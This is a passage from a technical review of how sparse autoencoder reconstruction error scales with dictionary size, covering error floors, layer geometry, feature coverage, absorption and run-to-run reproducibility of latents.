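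| Formula | Error on the small models | Error on the large models | Error on the large models, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor (2 parameters) | 4.7 percent | 22.0 percent | 22.1 percent |
| Power law with a floor (3 parameters) | 2.7 percent | 5.9 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Extended formula (5 parameters) | 2.1 percent | 33.4 percent | 23.3 percent |

The formula without a floor predicted losses that were too low because it could not fit the bend in the curve. The five-parameter formula was flexible enough to fit almost any bend, including bends caused by noise. Over such a narrow range of sizes, its terms have nearly the same shape, so tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the coefficients. Zhao and Ren measured this sensitivity with a condition number, which rose from 32 with three parameters to about 98,000 with five.

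The exact sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain, because the figures for the five-parameter formula appear to cover only finished models, while the 5.9 and 10.2 percent figures also cover earlier stages of training. The result also comes from one particular extended formula, with some of its exponents fixed in advance, and another might have done better. Still, it gives reason for caution about formulas like Peter and Søgaard's eight-parameter law.

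### Power laws against exponentials

Barkeshli and colleagues cite Clauset and colleagues' critique and ask whether these curves are really power laws. To test this, Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law plus a floor with an exponential plus a floor. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower for loss against the amount of data, and 5 to 100 times lower, with one exception, for loss against the number of parameters. They also found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half what it should be.

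An exponential levels off abruptly, so a power law can easily fit better than an exponential without fitting better than a curve that bends slowly. A close fit to existing runs also does not test extrapolation. The Pythia forecasts are stronger evidence for a power law with a floor, although they extend less than one order of magnitude beyond the fitted range.

A theory that explains the power law could justify extrapolating it further. One popular theory is that it comes from power laws in the training data, such as word frequencies. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), Zhao and Ren work through a version in which a model learns each feature the first time it appears. If the feature at rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^(−ζ), and not knowing it adds an error proportional to r^(−β), the reducible loss scales as the amount of data to the power −(β − 1)/ζ. With β = 1.5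 and ζ = 1.25, for example, that power is −0.4.

But Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models to predict random walks on a network in which neither the connections nor the walks had any power-law structure, and the loss still followed a power law. The pattern can evidently arise in more than one way, so a good fit does not show which mechanism is at work or at what size it will stop working.

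### Scores on particular tasks

Developers care about loss mainly because it tends to fall as models become more capable, but it tracks performance on individual tasks much less closely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

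The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and another did when they measured it on computer code. Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three showed clearly different trends between the studies. In one of these three cases, the models in one study covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show.

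In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on 66 tasks. For each task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy, and gave it the true future loss so that any error came from the conversion. The curves' predictions were off by 3.6 percentage points on average. A neural network that was trained on 144 earlier training runs, and was also given the loss on individual tokens and the accuracy so far, reduced this to 2.0 points. The curves' errors were about four times as large on model families trained differently from those in the fit as on new runs of familiar models.

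Loss can still be a good guide for choosing between model designs, even when a developer doesn't know in advance what either will be able to do. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. This method stops working when the training data change.

### Which practices carry over to sparse autoencoders

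The successful loss forecasts did not reach very far relative to their data. Measured in orders of magnitude, each extrapolated over a shorter distance than its fitted runs covered:

| Forecast | Range of the fitted runs | Distance beyond them | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | about 1,000,000-fold in compute | 10,000-fold in compute | not published |
| Lourie and colleagues, small models | 8.5-fold in parameters | 8-fold | no percentage given |
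| Zhao and Ren, Pythia, law with a floor | 20-fold in parameters | 9-fold | 6 to 10 percent |
| Zhao and Ren, Hoffmann's runs | more than 50-fold in parameters | about 4-fold | about 1 to 2 percent |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds for autoencoders, OpenAI's joint law, which covers roughly a tenfold range of dictionary sizes, could support forecasts up to about 1 million latents.

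Testing on larger held-out sizes and repeating runs with different seeds both carry over easily to autoencoders, because small ones take so little compute to train. If OpenAI's trend for training compute holds, fully training one dictionary of 1 million latents takes as much compute as training about 950 dictionaries of 16,384. Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely spaced sizes over many close together. To fit an autoencoder law with a floor, a team would need at least three sizes, plus a larger one to test the fit. Repeating runs would also avoid a weakness that Mlodozeniec and Frei point out in their language-model data, where each point comes from a single run.

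The range over all acceptable fits should be even easier to report for autoencoders than for language models, because at a fixed sparsity level the autoencoder law has only three unknowns, A, α and B. For a law of this size, Mlodozeniec and Frei could calculate each end of the guaranteed range in under a minute. The team still has to decide how much worse than the best fit an acceptable one may be. The scatter between repeated runs would be a better basis for that decision than a fixed tolerance such as 1 percent, which is not a confidence level.

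Thorough tuning matters too, but autoencoders may need it at different sizes than language models do. Language models become less sensitive to their settings as they grow, so Lourie and colleagues can concentrate their search on small models. The share of dead latents rose with size in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, which suggests that large autoencoders may be harder to train well. A team should therefore check its autoencoder settings at the largest size its budget allows as well as at the smallest.

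A fixed training recipe is the hardest practice to carry over. On one layer of one subject model, a team can keep the design, data and training method the same at every autoencoder size. OpenAI could keep its recipe fixed for GPT-4 because it trained the smaller models itself, with the same methods. For a forecast about a future subject model, the recipe also includes how the developer trains that model, which an interpretability team usually does not control. To keep that fixed, the team would need a series of smaller models from the same developer, trained in the same way as the future one.

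## Why does reconstruction error level off, and does it do so at every layer?

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the floor where reconstruction error levels off, so a planner needs to know what causes it. Since an infinitely large dictionary could reach zero error, the floor must be error that shrinks so slowly at achievable sizes that it looks constant. Some of this error may come from the activations, which could contain noise, features that need several directions, or curved structure that flat pieces match poorly. The rest may only reflect how teams trained their largest autoencoders and fitted the curves. Better training would reduce the error caused by poorly trained autoencoders but not the error caused by noise.

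### Noise and features with several dimensions

Gao and colleagues conjecture that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, and that error falls more slowly for the less structured ones. Pure noise would be the extreme case, because it has no recurring patterns to learn. They trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 16 percent of the error on real activations but less than 3 percent on noise.

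A modest amount of noise could bend an error curve the way a floor would. Suppose that at 1,000 latents, structured components account for an error of 0.40 and noise for 0.20, and that each part falls with its own exponent. At 1 million latents, the structured part might be about 0.07 and the noise 0.15. Noise would have grown from a third of the error to about 70 percent, and someone fitting a curve to the larger sizes could easily mistake it for a floor. The experiment shows that noise could have this effect, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any.

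Some features may also need more than one dimension. A model could store the day of the week as a position on a circle, which no single direction can represent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports experiments with autoencoders trained on artificial shapes like this. The loss kept falling through many thousands of latents for some shapes but levelled off very quickly for others, such as those whose points varied in their distance from the centre. This loss includes a sparsity penalty, so what remains at a plateau may be mostly the penalty, with little reconstruction error. The paper does not establish which shapes are typical of real language models.

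### Which part of the error stays constant

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error more directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Each token has an error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. They looked for a single matrix that predicts these vectors from the activations, and called the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

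Missing latents produce linear error. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the autoencoder has no latent for the third. It rebuilds (2, 4, 5) as (2, 4, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 5). A matrix that copies the third number and sets the other two to zero predicts every such error exactly. But if the autoencoder activates the wrong latents, or the right ones at the wrong strength, the error depends on which latents were active, and no single matrix can reproduce it.

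Engels and colleagues examined 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the model's activations predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, and they give about half as the overall figure. A linear formula predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation across tokens. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

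As dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity level, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle of their models. At the four other layers where Engels and colleagues could compare many sizes, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat, but they had too few autoencoders to be sure. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear error.

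To explain these results, they divide the error into three sources. The first is features missing from the dictionary, which a larger dictionary can add. The second is a dense component of the activations, such as noise, that no small set of directions can capture. The third is error that the autoencoder introduces by representing its known features imperfectly, and they suggest that this makes up most of the nonlinear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the fitted floor was higher than the constant nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary. They attribute this remainder to the dense component.

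If this explanation is right, part of the floor comes from the tool, and a better autoencoder might lower it. Engels and colleagues tried keeping the trained dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for a better combination of latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which suggests that poor choices of active latents are not the main cause. They could predict another 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error from the outputs of autoencoders on the model components just before the layer.

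The evidence for the three sources is mixed. To test their method, Engels and colleagues treated an autoencoder's own output as if it were an activation, so that they knew which features it contained, and added noise in controlled amounts. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, where the estimated nonlinear error was not constant even without noise. The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also differ less than expected. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part.

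### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Curved structure could also make error level off. A sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but two numbers are enough to specify a point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Rolling up the sheet curves it but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 2. Activations may likewise lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

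An autoencoder with few active latents can only match such a surface piece by piece, like small flat tiles covering the rolled sheet. Each tile touches the sheet at one point, and the gap between them grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point, so smaller tiles fit better. The number of extra tiles needed depends on the intrinsic dimension. Halving the tile width takes twice as many tiles on a thread, four times as many on a sheet, and about a million times as many on a surface with 20 dimensions.

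Halving the width of the tiles cuts the gap to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. With d dimensions, the squared error would fall as the number of tiles to the power −4/d, or −0.2 for 20 dimensions. This is only a rough guide, because an autoencoder does not lay tiles, but it shows how intrinsic dimension could set the rate at which error falls while curvature sets how large the error is for an autoencoder of a given size. In this picture, the error approaches zero as the number of tiles grows.

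### A separate law for each layer

Zaher and colleagues tested whether this kind of geometry explains why autoencoders improve faster at some layers than at others. They used 312 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they fitted a law with the same form as the reducible part of OpenAI's joint law. They mostly compared the width exponents at k = 50.

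They summarized the geometry of each layer with four measures, calculated from 50,000 activations, and used a separate 50,000 to measure the error:

- Intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these two distances are nearly equal.
- Curvature, estimated by fitting a flat surface to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. On a curved manifold, the second surface misses a larger share of the variance.
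- Tangent variation, which is how much the best-fitting flat surface rotates from one activation to the next.
- Heterogeneity, which is how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a small neighbourhood.

The width exponent starts high at the input, drops in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through the model, and is low again in the final layers. Even among the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with the most dictionary sizes, it varies by almost a factor of two, from 0.12 to 0.23.

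Zaher and colleagues reject the hypothesis that one exponent holds at every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone explained 93% of the variance in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%. When they predicted each layer's exponent from a fit to the other layers, these figures fell to 87% and 74%. In Gemma 2 2B, curvature explained 98% of the variance by either method.

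Leaving out one layer is an easy test because neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent and geometry. Zaher and colleagues therefore also divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the rest, excluding the layers next to it. They compared predictions based on geometry with those from formulas that use only a layer's depth. The table gives the share of variance explained, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

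| Predictor of the exponent | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, more flexible curve | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

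The depth curves fit the known layers extremely well but fail on held-out layers, just as overly flexible formulas fail on larger language models. Predictions based on geometry are much more accurate, partly because researchers can measure the geometry of the held-out layers directly.

The similarity between neighbouring layers also affects the result's statistical significance. Standard tests treat layers as independent, and for Gemma 2 9B they give p-values below one in ten billion. When Zaher and colleagues compared the real alignment of geometry and exponents with alignments shifted by one or more layers, the p-values were 0.024 for the 9B model and 0.038 for the 2B model. These are the lowest values this test can give with so few layers.

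### 150 artificial manifolds

Curvature and intrinsic dimension are strongly correlated across Gemma's layers, so data from these models are not enough to fully separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial manifolds in 128-dimensional space. Each began as a flat sheet with 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 sheets flat and bent the rest by adding random waves of a chosen height. On every manifold they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for all sizes.

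The main analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions, because with fewer dimensions 32 latents are enough to capture the bending directly:

| Share of variance explained by | Rate at which error falls | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature alone | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The autoencoders rebuilt the flat sheets almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. Curvature can evidently cause substantial error even when the data contain no noise. OpenAI's conjecture about unstructured components does not cover this case.

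But the experiment does not establish that the error has a floor. Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 latents as a stand-in for one and acknowledge that it may differ from the error of an infinitely large dictionary. In the rough calculation with tiles, the error eventually falls to zero, yet the same pattern would appear, with dimension setting the rate and curvature setting the error at the largest size.

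The two parts of the study also give different results for curvature, which was the best predictor of the exponent in Gemma but had almost no effect on the rate in the artificial data. Zaher and colleagues explain this by saying that curvature raises the floor, which makes the exponent look low if the fit has no floor term. But they also measured the rate on the artificial manifolds without a floor term, and it barely changed with curvature, so the experiment does not reproduce the flattening that is supposed to explain the Gemma result. Perhaps greater curvature raised the error there by the same factor at every dictionary size, which would leave the rate unchanged. Real activations also contain other sources of error, so curvature may affect them differently.

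### How firm is the wall?

Zaher and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the "geometric wall" in their study's title, but it supports slow progress better than a permanent limit. A few active latents can only produce points on a flat piece, so on a curved manifold some error lies outside that piece however many latents the dictionary has. But a larger dictionary can use a different flat piece at each point, and the error shrinks as the pieces get closer together. In an ICML abstract, Zaher and colleagues state that no sparse linear dictionary can match a curved manifold uniformly, but in the conclusion of the full paper they define the wall more cautiously, as error that larger dictionaries reduce only slowly over the sizes that teams can train.

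The direct evidence for floors in real models comes from six layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also have higher fitted floors. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so if the floors were ranked at random, the chance of this pattern appearing in both models would be about 1 in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

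Most of the other layers have only two dictionary sizes, so a low slope there could mean that the reducible error falls slowly or that the floor is high. This matters for the claim that no single exponent fits every layer. When Zaher and colleagues included a floor at the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponents were almost identical and the layers differed almost entirely in their floors. Their analysis shows convincingly that error falls at different speeds at different layers, but it is much less clear which part of the law varies.

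The larger dictionaries may also have had too little training, which would make the slopes too low, especially for the 9B model. Google trained its dictionaries of 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those of 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those of 1 million on 16 billion. If the smallest had just enough training and OpenAI's trend for GPT-4 applies, the largest needed about 60 billion. By the same estimate, the dictionaries of 128,000 latents that determine most slopes for the 9B model had about half the tokens they needed, and the dictionaries of 65,000 for the 2B model had about 80 percent.

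The shortfall in training may also differ between layers. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to finish training. Google's schedule depended only on dictionary size, so it may have left some layers less fully trained than others, which would look like a difference in scaling. Zaher and colleagues point out that geometry also predicted the rate in the artificial data, where every size followed the same training rule. Training budgets are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the dictionaries in that experiment had at most 4,096 latents.

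The same doubt applies to the constant nonlinear error, because Engels and colleagues used the same Gemma Scope autoencoders. A poorly trained autoencoder represents its features less accurately, so it introduces more error of its own. If the largest dictionaries had trained for longer, their nonlinear error might have fallen.

### From one layer to another

A planner can try the formula fitted at one layer on another, but has to measure the exponent and the floor again. How error changes with depth also differs between models. In Gemma 2 9B, error peaks in the middle layers, dips, and rises sharply in the last layers. Gao and colleagues found that error in GPT-2 small rises through most of the model and drops at the end.

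OpenAI fitted its scaling laws for GPT-4 to a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, close to where the exponent peaks in Gemma 2. If GPT-4 is similar, error at its middle layers falls more slowly with dictionary size than OpenAI's laws predict. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check this.

A team might be able to estimate the exponent early from geometry, which it can measure without training any autoencoders. Zaher and colleagues fitted the relation between curvature and exponent on Gemma 2 2B and used it to predict the exponents for Gemma 2 9B. The predictions explained 92 percent of the variance between layers, almost as much as a relation fitted to the 9B model itself. The two models belong to the same family and their autoencoders come from the same collection, so a team working on another family would need to check the relation on a few layers first. The estimate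 also covers only the slope between the measured sizes and doesn't include the error floor.

Differences between layers can considerably change the budget for a plan that has to cover the whole model. At a layer with a slope of 0.23, a dictionary four times as large cuts the error by 27 percent. At a layer with a slope of 0.12, the same cut takes a dictionary about 14 times as large. A planner who used the first layer's slope to budget for the second would provide less than a third of the latents needed, and only about an eighth of the compute if training tokens grow at the rate OpenAI measured.

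## Does lower reconstruction error mean that more features have been found?

Larger dictionaries find some features that smaller ones missed, but the error curve does not show how many, because extra latents can also lower the error by splitting a known feature into finer pieces or by merging features that often occur together.

### Anthropic's search for known concepts

Templeton and colleagues checked how many familiar concepts had a latent in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt about each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

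Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers' largest dictionary had latents they could find for only about 60 percent of them. The rebuilt activation may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often the concept appeared in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live (not dead) latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it had a 50% chance of including a concept that appears slightly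 less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for the same chance.

That is a long extrapolation. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, an 11-fold range, and a billion is about 85 times the largest. The threshold was similar in all four categories, which is some evidence that the rule is general. But the names were all single words with few other common meanings. The dictionaries also contain latents for concepts without a fixed name, such as inner conflict, and a word search cannot measure how often those occur. A word search makes mistakes even for single words, such as counting every use of "lead" as the element.

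The search would also take a great deal of compute. If a concept must appear in the training data a fixed number of times before an autoencoder learns it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Finding 85 times as many features would then take about 7,000 times the compute. OpenAI's trend for training tokens gives a lower figure of about 1,500 times. Both figures assume that the share of dead latents stays at 65 percent, although it rose with each larger dictionary.

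### One error curve, two different numbers of features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath show how error can fall smoothly while the dictionary finds far fewer features than it has latents. They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. The feature at rank i appears with a frequency p proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and giving it n latents reduces its error to n^(−b). Each latent serves only one feature, and features do not overlap, so the total error is

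L = Σ pᵢ · nᵢ^(−b), where Σ nᵢ = N

In the best division, one more latent would remove the same amount of error wherever it went. The gain from adding a latent to feature i is proportional to pᵢ · nᵢ^(−(1+b)). Setting this gain equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−g), where g = (1 + a)/(1 + b)

Suppose that the rarest feature found, at rank D, has one latent. Feature i then has (D/i)^g latents, and adding these up gives

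N = D^g · (1 + 2^(−g) + 3^(−g) + … + D^(−g))

If a is smaller than b, g is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−g). N is then proportional to D, so doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features found, and the error falls as N^(−a). If b is smaller than a, g is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), while the error falls as N^(−b). Most of the new latents go to features the dictionary already covers.

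A single feature with several dimensions can use many latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, each extra latent let the others cover a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

The two cases can produce the same error curve:

| Effect of 1,000 times as many latents | a = 0.05, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 0.05 |
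|---|---|---|
| Error | falls by 29 percent | falls by 29 percent |
| Features found | 1,000 times as many | 126 times as many |
| Frequency of the rarest feature found | about 1,400 times lower | about 1,400 times lower |

The last row matters for Anthropic's coverage study. In this model, a new feature gets a latent only if it is common enough that the latent removes at least as much error there as it would elsewhere. The threshold frequency therefore depends on the slope of the error curve. If the error falls as N^(−c), the threshold falls as N^(−(1+c)) in both cases. For small c, this is close to Anthropic's rule of one over the number of live latents, so we cannot use the rule to determine which case applies.

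The model gives some support to Anthropic's extrapolation. With c = 0.163, OpenAI's exponent for GPT-4 at k = 32, a once-in-a-billion concept would need about 540 million live latents instead of a billion, which is a modest difference for such a long extrapolation. But a planner still wouldn't know how many features lie above the threshold, or how many latents the common features use up.

Michaud and colleagues simulated a worst case in which only the most common feature could keep using extra latents, while every other feature needed exactly one. With 100 million latents, the dictionary found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the most common one.

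They also give evidence that real autoencoders avoid this. The values of b near 0.05 come from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, on which every point has the same strength. Real features vary in strength, and when the artificial features did too, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Latents crowded onto one small shape should also point in almost the same direction, but few latents in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries do. In one dictionary, they looked at latents that had a near-duplicate, and every near-duplicate was dead. This check could miss latents spread over a shape with many dimensions, where they would lie further apart. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

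### How quickly do feature frequencies fall?

The answer depends partly on a, which Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate from how often latents are active. They ranked the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by frequency and measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of about 32,000. They write that a would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

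This does not follow from their definition. They define the frequency at rank i as proportional to i^(−(1+a)), so the slope should equal −(1 + a). The measured slopes then give a = −0.26 and a = −0.43. A value of a between 0.5 and 0.7 would require slopes between −1.5 and −1.7.

The derivation assumes that a is positive, and a negative a is impossible for an infinite list of features because their frequencies would add up to infinity. A negative a is possible for a finite list, and it would always be smaller than b, so latents would not pile up on common features. Taken at face value, the corrected numbers therefore make that bad case less likely.

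But the slopes are weak evidence in either direction. They come from fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes rather than from the maximum-likelihood method of Clauset and colleagues. The ranks cover two orders of magnitude, but the frequencies vary only by a factor of about 30 in the smaller dictionary and 14 in the larger one. A lognormal distribution could easily look straight over such a short range. The range also leaves out the rarest latents, which matter most for a forecast about rare features. Each dictionary has thousands of latents, which would be enough data to apply the full method.

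The slopes also differ between the two dictionaries, so they partly reflect the tool. For example, if a common feature splits into several rarer latents, the curve becomes flatter. Peter and Søgaard's exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 for how often latents are active would put a between 0 and 0.20. Michaud and colleagues' other estimate, 0.07 to 0.34, is admittedly speculative and comes from scaling laws for language models. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a thousand times as many latents would find about 420 times as many features, a much smaller shortfall than in the table.

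### Splitting, merging and absorption

Real latents don't fit the model's assumption that each one belongs to a single feature. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, one latent for San Francisco became two and then eleven as dictionary size increased. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

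Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell whether a latent in a larger dictionary adds new information or finer detail. They inserted single latents from the larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in error. If the error fell, the latent had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent had duplicated information already there, and could instead replace the latents it overlapped with. Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small contained both kinds, and the error fell when the researchers added the first kind or swapped in the second, so lower error can come from either new information or finer detail.

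Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. This is sparser, but the nine latents capture no colours or shapes that the six didn't. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

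Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent. The latent for "short" had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from it, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

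Training for sparsity encourages this behaviour. Whenever "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so one latent can represent both while the general latent stays inactive. In an autoencoder with a fixed k, another latent can then be active instead, which can reduce the error further. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only together with another. They found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser dictionaries tended to have more of it. A coverage study like Anthropic's could still count "starts with S" as found, even though its latent misses some words that start with S.

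### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers know the true features, so they can check whether autoencoders with lower reconstruction error recover more of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs had about the same reconstruction error, each explaining about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent. As in Anthropic's study, the autoencoders found the most common features first.

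The design with the lowest error can be among the worst at recovering features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five designs on 16,384 artificial features, some of which were correlated or occurred only with a broader feature. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train smaller nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct on their own, recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved matching pursuit's reconstruction but worsened its recovery.

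Plascencia (2026) reports a more extreme result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. In 200 training runs on artificial data, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. The autoencoders used about ten times as many active latents as features present, which makes reconstruction much easier.

How a team measures error also affects which features the autoencoder finds. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* rescales artificial data so that errors in one direction count up to 10,000 times as much as errors in another. Undoing the rescaling before training raised the recovery score from 0.51 to 0.91, although the data contained the same information. In a related experiment where the features were sparse in the rescaled data, undoing the rescaling made recovery worse.

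Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, forcing each latent to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). These autoencoders still explained about 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for ordinary ones. But the restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that start. The restricted autoencoders may therefore have learned a good deal about the features.

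Most of these experiments compare designs at one dictionary size, so they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that larger dictionaries of the same design cover rarer concepts. They do show that a team cannot assume a design with lower error will find more features.

### Do repeated runs find the same latents?

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, but researchers can train the same autoencoder again from a different random initialization and compare the latents. If reconstruction error measured how many of the model's features an autoencoder had found, two runs with the same error should find mostly the same features.

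Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent from one training run with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent between dictionaries of 32,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other runs. Also on Pythia, the overlap fell with a larger dictionary or a higher k, both of which normally lower reconstruction error, but rose with longer training.

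In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the reconstruction error from 0.138 to 0.098, but the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 percent and the stable share fell from 62 to 50 percent. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and at k = 64 about 8 percent of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

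Dictionary size had mixed effects on the unstable share:

| Subject model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22 percent | 16 percent | 9 percent |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6 percent | 10 percent | 47 percent |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |

Larger dictionaries find more latents that reappear, though usually not in proportion to their size. The share of these stable latents fell between the smallest and largest dictionaries in seven of the nine cases that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Their number still rose, from about 9,200 to 31,600 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, because the largest dictionaries were four times the size of the smallest. Some of the additional stable latents may be finer pieces of features that the smaller dictionary already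 had.

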